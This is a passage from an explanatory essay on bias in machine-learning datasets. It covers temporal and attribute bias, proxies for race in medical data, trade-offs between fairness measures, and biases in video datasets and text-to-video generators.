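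Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias Begins with Data* that fairness studies still commonly rely on Adult and a few other well-known datasets. They tested seven methods for reducing bias on 44 datasets, with various choices of protected attribute, and found that the ranking of the methods varied considerably and that no method was best throughout. A method's success on Adult, which records incomes from 1994, is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a lender's applicants today.

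Ding and colleagues also compared models trained on the two periods. In the 1994 data, the model correctly identified 58.0 per cent of white high earners and 46.5 per cent of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. In the 2018 data, the figures were 66.5 and 51.7 per cent, a gap of 14.8 points, although the dataset was about 32 times as large. The comparison is rough because $50,000 marks a different point in the income distribution in each year. But neither model was out of date, since each made predictions for the same year as its training data. Ding and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to social inequality reflected in the data, and newer data of the same kind would not remove the gap.

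### A model trained on text from 1955

A model can have historical bias without temporal bias. A language model trained only on text published in 1955, and used that year to write about an engineer and a secretary, would make the engineer a man and the secretary a woman, as most writers of the time would have done. Its training text would be current, so there would be no temporal bias. There would still be historical bias if the division of labour described in the text was unjust and the model did harm by repeating it.

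If someone uses the same model today, it still has the historical bias, but its training data is also out of date. It underestimates how many engineers are women, and it may take "computer" to mean a person who does calculations. The second error need not involve any injustice, so temporal bias can occur without historical bias. A model trained on today's text and used today could have historical bias alone.

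The research on word embeddings supports this example, and Suresh and Guttag cite it to show that a model trained on one decade's text reflects that decade's biases. Garg and colleagues found that the link between occupations and men weakened after the 1950s, so replacing the 1955 text with today's would probably remove part of the association between engineering and men. The rest would match what people write now, and newer data cannot settle the moral question of whether a model should repeat it.

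Temporal bias depends on the distance between the period of the data and the period the user is asking about, so old text is not a defect in itself. A historian who wants to know how people wrote about engineers in 1955 should prefer the model trained on older text, because a model trained on today's text would have temporal bias for that question.

For a real language model, that distance is hard to express as a single number. Developers usually train such models on text from many years, and the date they stopped collecting it shows only how old the newest documents are. If most of the text about an occupation comes from earlier decades, the model may describe the occupation as it was then. The text also tends to cover the latest events thinly, because people keep writing about a year long after it has ended.

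Text that survives from 1955 also does not fully represent what people wrote then. Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, discuss a similar problem in museum collections. They used existing image models to estimate the dates of 6,000 artworks made between 1401 and 2000. The models' representations contained usable information about dates, but Schneider and Bell argue that this information partly reflects which objects institutions chose to collect, preserve and digitise. An archive of 1955 text would likewise contain more from newspapers and publishers than from private letters.

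### Does temporal bias need its own category?

Suresh and Guttag do not seem to consider temporal bias a separate category, since they count the 30-year-old data from Boston as representation bias. Schneider and Bell similarly treat the distortion in museum data as a form of data bias rather than something separate.

For Boston, the answer depends on what has changed. If the city has more elderly residents than it had 30 years ago, the old sample under-represents them, which is representation bias. A developer could correct it by adding records of elderly people or giving the existing ones more weight. But if residents of the same age, job and income now behave differently, no group is missing. In the loan example, the file might already contain 10,000 people from group B, and adding another 10,000 records from the same year would still give a default rate of 20 per cent, which is no longer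 correct.

A change in $P(X)$ alone is therefore representation bias that develops over time, whereas a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ needs its own name. Temporal bias is also a useful category in practice, because a dataset that passes a check against its target population when new can become biased later even if its records stay the same. Developers therefore have to repeat the check.

Individual labels can also become wrong over time. Quaresmini and Primiero (2023), in *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, discuss software that labels photographs of faces by gender, a practice they oppose. A label that was correct when recorded may be wrong after the person has transitioned, and a list with only "male" and "female" has no correct label for non-binary people. Common tools for finding label errors assume that each example has one correct label that never changes. Quaresmini and Primiero propose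 estimating how likely a label is to change within a given period, and rechecking both the labels and the list of options when that period ends. Their proposal is theoretical, and how long a label should remain valid would depend on the dataset and the task.

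## Attribute bias between groups

Dong and colleagues define attribute bias as a difference between demographic groups in the distribution of any feature. The definition applies to tables as well as networks and does not refer to labels, models or harm. A dataset can be current, complete and free of errors and still have attribute bias, which may or may not lead to unfair predictions.

### Measuring the difference

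Dong and colleagues measure attribute bias with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that values must be moved to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Computer scientists also call it the earthmover distance, and *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* compares it to the least work needed to move a pile of sand into a new shape.

When two groups are the same size and the feature is a single number, the plan with the smallest total distance pairs people in order, from lowest to highest. Suppose three people in group A earn $20,000, $30,000 and $70,000, and three in group B earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. The pairs differ by $10,000, $10,000 and $20,000, so the distance between the groups is the average of these, about $13,300. Both groups earn $40,000 on average, so comparing averages would show no difference.

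In one of Dong and colleagues' simulated networks, each feature follows a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 for men and −1.5 for women, and a variance of 1 for both. The smallest shift that makes the women's distribution match the men's raises every woman's value by 3, so the distance between the two distributions is 3. A rule that selects everyone above 0 would select 93.3 per cent of the men and 6.7 per cent of the women.

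For a dataset with $M$ features, Dong and colleagues take the average distance:

$$b_{\text{attr}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} W\big(P_m^{0},\, P_m^{1}\big)$$

Here $P_m^{0}$ and $P_m^{1}$ are the distributions of feature $m$ in the two groups. The features are normalised first so that a salary in dollars does not outweigh an age in years.

They applied the measure to six real networks and trained a standard graph neural network on each. The table gives the measure in thousandths and the model's selection-rate gap in percentage points.

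| Network | Groups differ by | Attribute bias | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bank clients | Sex | 6.33 | 43.1 |
| Credit card users | Age | 2.46 | 12.9 |
| Defendants released on bail | Race | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Slovak social network, sample n | Region | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Students on Facebook | Sex | 0.53 | 1.3 |
| Slovak social network, sample z | Region | 0.43 | 5.7 |

The gaps tend to be larger where the measure is higher, which is some evidence that the measure captures something relevant. But there are only six networks, and the links between people may account for part of each gap.

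The size of an attribute bias score is hard to interpret. The German data score only 0.00633, yet the model favours one sex by 43 points. The score is an average over features, so a sharp difference between the groups in one feature barely affects it if a hundred others do not differ. Chance raises the score, because two samples of 100 people drawn from the same bell curve typically have distributions almost 0.2 standard deviations apart. Nearly every real dataset therefore has some attribute bias under the definition.

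### From a feature to a score

The distance limits how far apart two groups' average scores can be, provided the score changes gradually. Let $f(x)$ be the score of a person whose feature has the value $x$, and suppose that it changes by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature. The cheapest plan pairs each person in group A, with value $x_i$, with a person in group B, with value $y_i$. The gap between the average scores is then

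$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f(y_i)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big|f(x_i)-f(y_i)\big| \;\le\; L\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|x_i-y_i| \;=\; L\,W.$$

In the simulated data, where $W$ is 3, the average of a score that changes by at most 0.1 per unit can differ by at most 0.3 between men and women. A score that rises by exactly 0.1 per unit reaches this limit. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality implies that, for any two distributions, some score comes arbitrarily close to the limit. Most scores stay below it. In the income example, a score that rises linearly with income has the same average in both groups, although the distance between the groups is not zero.

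*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) applies this inequality to fairness. It considers a classifier that gives each person a probability of being selected. The classifier is fair to individuals if any two people's probabilities differ by no more than the distance between them, which measures how different they are for the task. The paper proves that if a classifier meets this condition, the gap in selection rates between two groups cannot exceed the earthmover distance between the groups. Treating similar people similarly therefore produces nearly equal selection rates when the groups are similar, but it permits a large gap when they are not.

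The bound fails for an ordinary yes-or-no decision. If everyone in group A scores 0.51, everyone in group B scores 0.49, and the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, then it approves all of group A and none of group B, although the groups are only 0.02 apart. The decision jumps from no to yes at the cutoff, so no finite $L$ describes it. Under Dwork and colleagues' rule, two people 0.02 apart must have nearly the same chance of approval, such as 49 and 51 per cent. The lender would have to decide by lottery, which many applicants would find hard to accept.

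Shifts around a shared cutoff also occur in practice. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 models that detect conditions such as pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each model had one cutoff for all patients. The researchers compared racial groups within each of two hospitals, because a difference in the combined data could be a difference between hospitals. In neither hospital did any model differ significantly between racial groups in how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without it. At the cutoff, however, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models in one hospital and 54 in the other. The typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays in the first hospital and 6 in the second. ("Healthy" here means free of the condition in question.)

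This happens when one group's scores are slightly higher overall. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used image encoders they had pretrained on racially balanced data, so it does not require an imbalance at that stage. They warn that the groups might still differ in ranking by too little for their tests to detect, and that a significant difference does not mean a model is unfair. Their results suggest checking the cutoff for each group before retraining a model.

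### Differences hidden in combinations

Measuring one feature at a time can also completely miss a difference between groups. Suppose a file records two facts about each applicant, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The two answers always match in group A and always differ in group B.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Product | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Group A | −1 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
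| Group B | 1 | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| Group B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 50% |

Each feature is 1 for half of the applicants in each group, so both distances and $b_{\text{attr}}$ are zero. Yet the product of the two features identifies every applicant's group. This is a counterexample to Dong and colleagues' claim that there is "no clue" to tell the groups apart if the distance is zero for every feature.

Even a simple model can turn the hidden difference into unequal treatment. A lender that requires a yes on both questions approves half of group A and nobody in group B. An analyst could detect the problem by measuring the distance between the groups' joint distributions, which include every combination of values. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of features, and most datasets contain too few people to estimate how common each combination is.

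Medical data provide a close parallel. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used existing models that convert a chest X-ray into several hundred numbers. They altered the numbers to remove the information about age, race and sex that a weighted sum could extract. They then tested whether new classifiers could still distinguish the sexes, measuring how often each ranked a random patient of one sex above a random patient of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one image model, the weighted sum's score fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network, which can use combinations of the numbers, still scored 0.994.

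### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A developer cannot make a model ignore sex or race just by deleting that column, because other features can identify a person's group. Dwork and colleagues call the remaining information a redundant encoding. They describe a 2010 newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted visitors to a credit card company's website into 66 market segments, using facts such as where they shopped. One segment, "White Picket Fences", consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a household income of just over $50,000. The credit card company used the segments to decide which card to show each visitor. If some segments contained mostly members of one race, the company could steer those visitors towards worse cards without recording anyone's race.

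Several weak proxies for an attribute can combine into a strong one. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the race of intensive-care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 white patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The two groups had almost the same vital signs. A typical heart rate was 87 for Black patients and 84 for white patients, and a typical breathing rate was 19 for both. Still, their best model rated a random Black patient as more likely to be Black than a random white patient 74 per cent of the time.

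Much of the information came from the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen by shining light through the skin. Earlier research had found that skin colour affects its readings. When the researchers used its oxygen readings with heart and breathing rates, the result was 0.72. With oxygen readings from a tube in an artery instead, it fell to 0.60. Part of the difference between the groups therefore probably came from the instrument rather than the patients, which illustrates how measurement bias can cause attribute bias.

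### Race in medical images

Proxies for race also occur in medical images, which have no race column to delete. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals whose images were not used in training, and 0.80 to 0.90 on chest CT scans from other sources.

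The researchers then looked for the source of the information. They predicted race from other facts about the patients, without the images:

| Information used | Result |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses, in the dataset where they were most informative | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build combined | 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray itself | above 0.95 |

None of these facts came close to explaining the models' success. The researchers also could not trace the information to any one part of the image. In most cases, a ninth of the X-ray was almost as informative as the whole. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes, human experts could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the models still predicted race well. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making such models "colorblind" could be impossible.

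Later studies disagree about what the models detect. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a model had confidently classified as showing white or Asian patients, and attributed the model's success largely to non-biological confounders. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound recordings of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately, but predicted race less well and did not transfer reliably between institutions. The researchers think these models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large datasets. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several such explanations for X-rays, but could not test every one. The dispute matters for prevention because a hospital can standardise how staff take images but cannot change a patient's anatomy. Under either explanation, withholding the patient's recorded race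 does not prevent a model from inferring it.

Whether a model trained to diagnose disease uses this information is a separate question. Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use it, but they trained theirs to predict race and did not establish any new disparities in diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) notes that a model that can learn race does not necessarily exploit it. It describes earlier work in which models that diagnosed a single disease contained about as much information about race as a model trained on everyday photographs. Models that relied heavily on race for diagnosis would be expected to contain more.

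Askari and Golnari provide further evidence that a model can contain information about a group attribute without its errors differing much between groups. Their image models represented sex almost perfectly, but the diagnostic models built on them wrongly classified men and women as healthy at nearly the same rate. For age, however, the gap in this error between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 17 to 5 percentage points in one image model after the researchers removed the linear information about demographics, so some of the gap had depended on that information. A developer cannot tell from the presence of a proxy which of these situations applies, and needs to compare the model's errors between groups.

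### Identity words in text

Text can mention a protected attribute directly, as when a comment refers to its author's religion or sexual orientation. Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. If most of the training comments that mention a particular group are abusive, a classifier trained by empirical risk minimisation may learn to treat the group's name alone as a sign of abuse. It may then flag a harmless remark such as "my neighbours are Muslim".

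*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) proposes replacing the identity word with another, such as "Christian", and checking how much the score changes. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this test measures the model's response to one feature while the rest of the comment stays the same.

The paper studies three remedies. Blindness hides identity words from the classifier. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. Counterfactual logit pairing leaves the comments unchanged but penalises the model during training if its scores for the original and swapped versions differ.

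Hiding identity words has the same weakness as deleting a column, because words such as "mosque" or "Ramadan" may remain. The paper also checks whether the methods work for identity words left out of training, and considers whether they might reduce accuracy or fairness between groups. Equal scores are not always right, because a joke that relies on a stereotype about one religion may be abusive but make no sense if the religion is changed.

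### Is a difference unfair in itself?

Dong and colleagues defend their use of the word "bias" by noting that many fairness studies treat a difference in distributions as a sign of bias. One argument for doing so is that such a difference makes discrimination easy to carry out and disguise. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up 10 per cent of a population. Nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, compared with one in ten of everyone else. A company that shows worse loan offers to people with low scores can claim to treat similar people alike. But if it wants to avoid the minority, it can replace the worse offer with a hostile advertisement, which would drive away 90 per cent of the minority and only 10 per cent of the majority without using group membership.

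Another argument is that the difference may result from unequal opportunity, as in the earlier example of exam scores that reflect the quality of applicants' schools. Dwork and colleagues mention a view behind affirmative action that a college should compare the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group with the strongest from other groups, even if the disadvantaged applicants have lower scores.

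The main objection to calling differences between groups a bias is that the word suggests a defect, while many of these differences are harmless or useful. A hospital would not want to erase the difference in blood pressure between younger and older patients, because doctors need to know whose blood pressure is high.

Making groups look the same can even harm the people it is meant to protect. In another of Dwork and colleagues' examples, the most talented members of a minority go into engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that knows only the majority's customs recruits people with a background in economics. Because it ignores group membership, it may hire both groups at equal rates and still miss the minority's best candidates. A firm could also abuse equal rates by deliberately interviewing weak minority candidates so that it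 can later justify rejecting the group.

The arguments against treating every difference as unfair are stronger. The hostile advertisement shows that a company can use a difference to discriminate, but the wrong is in how the company uses it. The argument from unequal opportunity depends on how the difference arose, which the distributions do not show. Attribute bias is therefore best understood as a description of the data. A critic who calls it unfair must also explain why the feature should not influence the decision, or why the recorded difference is misleading.

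People who agree that a difference between groups is unfair must still choose what to equalise. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that, under stated assumptions, the most accurate predictions that have the same distribution in every group cannot also satisfy a rule like Dwork and colleagues', which limits how differently a model may treat similar people. One assumption is that the original predictions differ between groups, since otherwise they would need no correction.

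### When groups have different base rates

The choice between fairness measures becomes harder when the outcome is more common in one group. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. In the earlier table of 200 loan applicants, the base rate for repayment is 65 per cent in group A and 35 per cent in group B. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an equation that shows why different base rates force this choice.

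Let $p$ be the share of a group who would repay, and $v$ the share of its approved applicants who would. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of defaulters whom it approves. In a group of $N$ people, the lender approves $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ repayers and $N(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$ defaulters. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is $(1-v)/v$, so

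$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})} = \frac{1-v}{v}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have different values of $p$, then $v$, FNR and FPR cannot all be equal between them. The exception is when no approved applicant defaults, because $v$ is then 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups. The table shows three ways a lender could approve applicants from groups A and B.

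| What the lender equalises | Approved who repay (A, B) | Repayers refused (A, B) | Defaulters approved (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores, as in the earlier example | 80%, 80% | 8%, 43% | 43%, 8% |
| Repayment among approved, and refusals of repayers | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 37%, 11% |
| Both error rates | 88%, 68% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |

Under the last policy, a repayer has the same chance of refusal in either group, but nearly a third of the approved applicants from group B default. An investor would object to that, while a repayer from group B would object more to the first policy. Equal selection rates would also conflict with accuracy, because a perfect model would approve 65 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B. The lender could equalise the rates only by refusing some repayers or approving some applicants who would default.

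Different base rates also explain why a developer cannot always remove attribute bias and keep scores calibrated in both groups. If scores are calibrated in each group, the average score equals the base rate, which is 0.65 for group A and 0.35 for group B. The scores come from the features, so the features, or combinations of them, must differ between the groups. Removing every such difference would give both groups the same distribution of scores, and its average could not match both base rates.

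The equation assumes the labels are correct. If group B's lower repayment rate is partly due to recording errors, the real base rates may be closer together and the conflict smaller than it appears. Checking the labels should therefore come before choosing which measure to give up.

### Attribute bias and the link between group and label

Image researchers often use "bias" to mean a correlation between group and label in the training data. For example, if most of the blond people in a collection of photographs are women, a model trained to recognise blond hair may learn to use women's faces as a cue and misclassify blond men.

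*A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 415 papers and found widespread confusion between two problems. One is uneven performance, which corresponds to an error-rate gap, as when a face recognition system makes more errors for one group. The review suggests that too little training on an under-represented group may cause this. The other is dependence between predictions and group membership, which corresponds to a selection-rate gap, as when a bank's model approves one group more often. The review suggests that this comes from a correlation between group and label. Several papers named one problem as their motivation and then addressed the other.

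A perfect model of the loan applicants would have no error-rate gap but a selection-rate gap of 30 points. Li and colleagues' formal definition counts this gap as bias of the second type. Their narrower informal description refers to a model that depends on demographic attributes to make predictions. A model that uses only income could have the same gap without depending on sex in that sense.

The word "attribute" also has two meanings, which adds to the confusion. Li and colleagues use it for the characteristic that a model should not rely on, such as sex, or the texture of an object in a photograph, while Dong and colleagues use it for any feature in the data. Attribute bias in Dong and colleagues' sense is therefore a link between group and features, while the bias Li and colleagues describe is a link between group and label.

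Attribute bias and a correlation between group and label can each occur without the other. If women and men repay at the same rate but work in different occupations, the data has attribute bias but group and label are uncorrelated. In the example with two yes-or-no features, suppose everyone in group A repays and everyone in group B defaults. Group and label are then perfectly correlated, although neither feature taken alone differs between the groups. A model that can combine the two features will approve all of group A and refuse all of group B, even though Dong and colleagues' measure of attribute bias is zero.

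## The four biases in video datasets

Guo and colleagues claim that the four biases are widely present in video datasets, but their only citation for this is a paper about network traffic, not training data. *End-to-end Transport for Video QoE Fairness*, by Nathan, Sivaraman and colleagues, presents a method for sharing an internet connection among people who are streaming video. "Fairness" in the title means that the viewers get a similarly good picture.

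*A survey on bias in visual datasets* (Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) covers both images and video and sorts bias into three types. Selection bias comes from how subjects get into a dataset, framing bias from how a picture shows them, and label bias from wrong or badly defined labels. Selection bias includes representation bias, and label bias is close to measurement bias. Framing bias has no exact counterpart among the four, but a consistent difference in how pictures show two groups would be attribute bias. In one study of news photographs, 59 per cent of obese people were shown with their heads out of frame, compared with 6 per cent of people who were not overweight. Most of the survey's examples are still photographs, so the evidence on video has to come from studies of particular datasets and models.

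### Many frames, few people

A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second contains 300 images, but they all show the same person in the same place. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such overlapping data are worth. If $N$ frames come from clips of $m$ frames each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two frames of the same clip, then for estimating an average they are worth about as much as

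$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. Suppose a dataset has one such clip of each of 100 people, and $\rho$ is 0.9. Its 30,000 frames are then worth about 111 independent ones. Doubling the length of every clip would add almost nothing, while filming another 100 people would double the figure. If five of the 100 people belong to a minority, they supply 1,500 frames, which looks like plenty, but the model has still seen only five of them. Counting frames can therefore hide representation bias.

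UCF-101 was for years a standard dataset for action recognition, in which software names what a person in a video is doing. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) reports that UCF-101's 13,320 clips come from only about 2,500 videos, and that seven of the clips show the same person brushing their hair. If a developer splits such clips at random, the model may train on six of the seven and be tested on the last, which it can label correctly by recognising the bathroom. To test how a model handles new people, the developer has to keep all clips of each person on the same side of the split.

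Kay and colleagues designed Kinetics, a collection of 306,245 YouTube clips of 400 actions, to avoid this. They kept one clip per video, which removed about 20 per cent of the clips that human checkers had approved. Many duplicates remained because YouTube users reuse one another's footage, and a search for near-identical clips removed a further 15 per cent. Someone who posts many videos can still appear in many clips.

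Representation bias can arise when a dataset covers too few places. Fabbrizzi and colleagues note that the Berkeley Driving Dataset has scenes from only four US cities, so a self-driving car trained on it would probably do worse in cities that look different. More hours of driving in the same four cities would not remove this bias. Fabbrizzi and colleagues also describe research that linked poorer recognition of dark-skinned pedestrians to under-representation, both because there were few examples and because training favoured the larger group.

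### "Representation bias" in action recognition

Action recognition researchers use "representation bias" in a different sense, which comes from *RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018). Here, a representation is a way of describing a video to a model, for instance by the objects in it. A dataset is biased towards a representation if a model can identify the actions well from that description alone. "Playing piano" is the only action in UCF-101 that involves a piano, so a piano detector can identify it without any information about movement.

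For a dataset $D$ and a representation $\phi$, the bias is

$$B(D,\phi) = \ln\frac{M(D,\phi)}{M_{\text{rnd}}}$$

where $M(D,\phi)$ is the accuracy a model reaches with that representation and $M_{\text{rnd}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of zero means that the representation is no help. Li and colleagues took networks already trained on photographs and fitted a simple classifier to their output. It judged 25 separate frames from each clip and averaged the results, so it had no information about the order of events. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, give the accuracy behind one of the scores. Features of the background alone identify the right action in 59.7 per cent of UCF-101 clips, against 1 per cent for guessing, which makes the score 4.09.

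The table shows the scores for objects in four of the eight datasets that Li and colleagues compared. The last column converts each score back into an approximate accuracy.

| Dataset | Actions | Random guessing | Score for objects | Accuracy from objects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 17% | 1.47 | 73% |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 1% | 4.33 | 76% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 0.25% | 4.51 | 23% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 2.1% | 1.48 | 9% |

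Li and colleagues call Kinetics the most biased dataset. They created Diving48 from competitive dives, which all take place in similar surroundings, and describe its bias as equivalent to KTH's. The accuracies suggest that the two are not equivalent, since still frames are enough to classify nearly three-quarters of KTH's clips correctly but less than a tenth of Diving48's. Their scores are similar because the score compares accuracy with guessing, which is much easier with six actions than with 48. A dataset with six actions cannot score above 1.8, even if still frames are enough to classify every clip. The score is therefore a poor way to compare datasets with different numbers of actions.

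The way Kay and colleagues collected Kinetics may have contributed to its bias. To find the right ten seconds of each video, they used software trained on still images, which probably favoured actions recognisable from a single frame.

A model that relies on such cues can fail when they are missing. *Mimetics* is a set of clips in which people mime actions, often without the usual objects or setting. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), a model trained on Kinetics correctly classified 54.5 per cent of Kinetics clips but only 18.9 per cent of Mimetics clips. The model could use movement, yet its Mimetics score was only slightly higher than the 18.4 per cent scored by a model designed for still images. Mimes also exaggerate their movements, so the missing objects may not explain the whole drop.

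None of this is representation bias in Suresh and Guttag's sense, because it does not depend on which people are in the data. A model trained on a dataset with every group in the right proportion could still recognise basketball from the court.

### "Temporal bias" in video search

Video search software takes a sentence such as "a person opens the door" and marks when this happens in a video. In this field, a dataset has temporal bias if the moments people search for cluster at certain positions in the video. *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (Otani, Nakashima and colleagues, 2020) reports such clusters in two standard datasets. In Charades-STA, a set of scripted everyday scenes, the moments often start at the very beginning and last about a fifth of the video. Moments described with "open" tend to come early, and those with "leave" at the end.

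Otani and colleagues wrote programs that exploited these patterns without seeing the videos. An answer counted as correct if the predicted and true moments overlapped for more than half of the total time they covered. Random guesses met this standard for 10.8 per cent of the sentences in Charades-STA. A program that used only the first verb of each sentence did better than several published models that had access to the video. On the other dataset, ActivityNet Captions, a program that used the whole sentence came close to the best models.

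The researchers then cut the test videos into short segments and shuffled them. One leading model gave exactly the same answer as before in 67.9 per cent of cases on ActivityNet Captions, so it was making little use of what the videos showed. *Can Shuffling Video Benefit Temporal Bias Problem* (2022) explains that ordinary tests had not revealed this because the training and test sets had similar patterns. Researchers have since divided the datasets so that moments fall at different positions in the training and test videos. *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* (2025) gives a later example of the problem. Most training moments described with "play" fall in the first half of the video, and a standard model placed its answer there even when the right moment came later.

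Olteanu and colleagues use "temporal bias" to mean changes in populations or behaviour over months and years, whereas these positions are measured from the start of a clip. Even a dataset filmed yesterday could have the clusters. The clusters do not fit the other three categories either, unless they differ between groups of people or make the software work worse for some users.

There is less evidence of temporal bias in Olteanu and colleagues' sense. Kinetics changes after collection because its creators distribute it as a list of YouTube links, so it loses clips when videos disappear from the site. In 2019, Choi and colleagues could obtain only 76,103 of the about 80,000 training videos in the part of Kinetics they used. Such losses could also cause representation bias if some groups remove their videos more often than others, but the count does not show whose videos were missing.

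### Who appears in Kinetics

Kay and colleagues made a preliminary check of whether men or women dominated each action in Kinetics. In 340 of the 400 actions, neither did, or the person's gender was mostly impossible to tell, for instance because only hands were visible. The other 60 include "shaving beard" and "dunking basketball", which mostly show men, and "cheerleading", which mostly shows women.

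An imbalance of this kind is not necessarily representation bias. Most people who shave a beard are men, so an accurate sample would show the same. For basketball, the cause could be who plays, who uploads videos or which videos YouTube's search returns, and the counts cannot distinguish between these causes. The imbalance also seemed to do little harm. For example, the model correctly classified every clip of women playing poker, although most players in the data were men. But each action had only 100 test clips, and probably few of the poker clips showed women, so a perfect result is weak evidence.

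Age made more difference. The model misclassified many clips of crying people who were not babies. This is probably representation bias, if babies dominate the training clips for that action. The model also seemed to recognise adults wrestling in a ring better than children wrestling at home, but Kay and colleagues could not tell whether age or setting was responsible. If it was the setting, this was attribute bias, because the model relied on the background, which differed between age groups. A giveaway cue can therefore cause unequal errors across age groups even if it has nothing to do with age.

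The age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found in YouTube clips of celebrities is easier to classify, because the same reasoning about historical bias applies to these clips as to celebrity photographs.

### The same movement in seven skin tones

Real videos of different people also differ in clothing, lighting and movement. To isolate skin tone, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert used computer animation in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026). They rendered ten motion clips for each of 20 actions in seven skin tones, keeping everything else the same. They tested three models trained on Kinetics, after dropping two that did little better than guessing on animated videos.

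All three models sometimes changed their answer when only the skin tone changed, and the most accurate one did so most often. In one case, a model correctly labelled a cartwheel when the figure had light skin, but labelled it capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure had dark skin.

The researchers also tested whether some pairs of skin tones changed the models' answers more often than others. Several did at first, but with 21 pairs and three models, about three comparisons would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, nearly all the significant results disappeared. The researchers acknowledge that the animation may have been too unrealistic to reveal a consistent pattern. The test also counted changed answers rather than errors, and a model's original answer may have been wrong. Without a comparison such as a change of shirt colour, it is unclear whether skin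 tone affects these models more than any other visible detail.

We would expect the capoeira mistake if the capoeira clips in Kinetics mostly show people with dark skin. But the researchers did not count the people in the clips by skin tone, so we cannot assign the mistake to one of the four biases. It would point to historical bias if the clips accurately show who practises capoeira, and to representation bias if they leave out light-skinned practitioners.

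### Text-to-video generators

Generators such as OpenAI's Sora make videos from written descriptions. OpenAI has not given researchers access to Sora's training data, so they can only study its output. In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) gave Sora 12 short prompts, such as "A CEO working", ten times each. Every nurse and secretary was a woman, and every muscular person was a man. When the researchers added that the CEO "could be male or female", all ten videos still showed men. If Sora showed men half the time, all ten videos in a set would show men about once in 1,000 sets. If it showed men three-quarters of the time, this would happen about once in 18 sets. Ten videos are therefore enough to rule out an even split, but not to measure the imbalance.

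Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,660 videos in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, including 30 for each of 17 occupations and seven awards. They used CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers, to measure whether the videos for each occupation or award were more similar to Sora's videos of men or of women, and of European Americans or African Americans. Across the occupations, the scores correlated with the actual percentages of men (0.93) and white workers (0.83). Across the awards, they correlated with the percentages of male winners (0.88) and non-Black winners (0.99), although seven awards is a very small sample.

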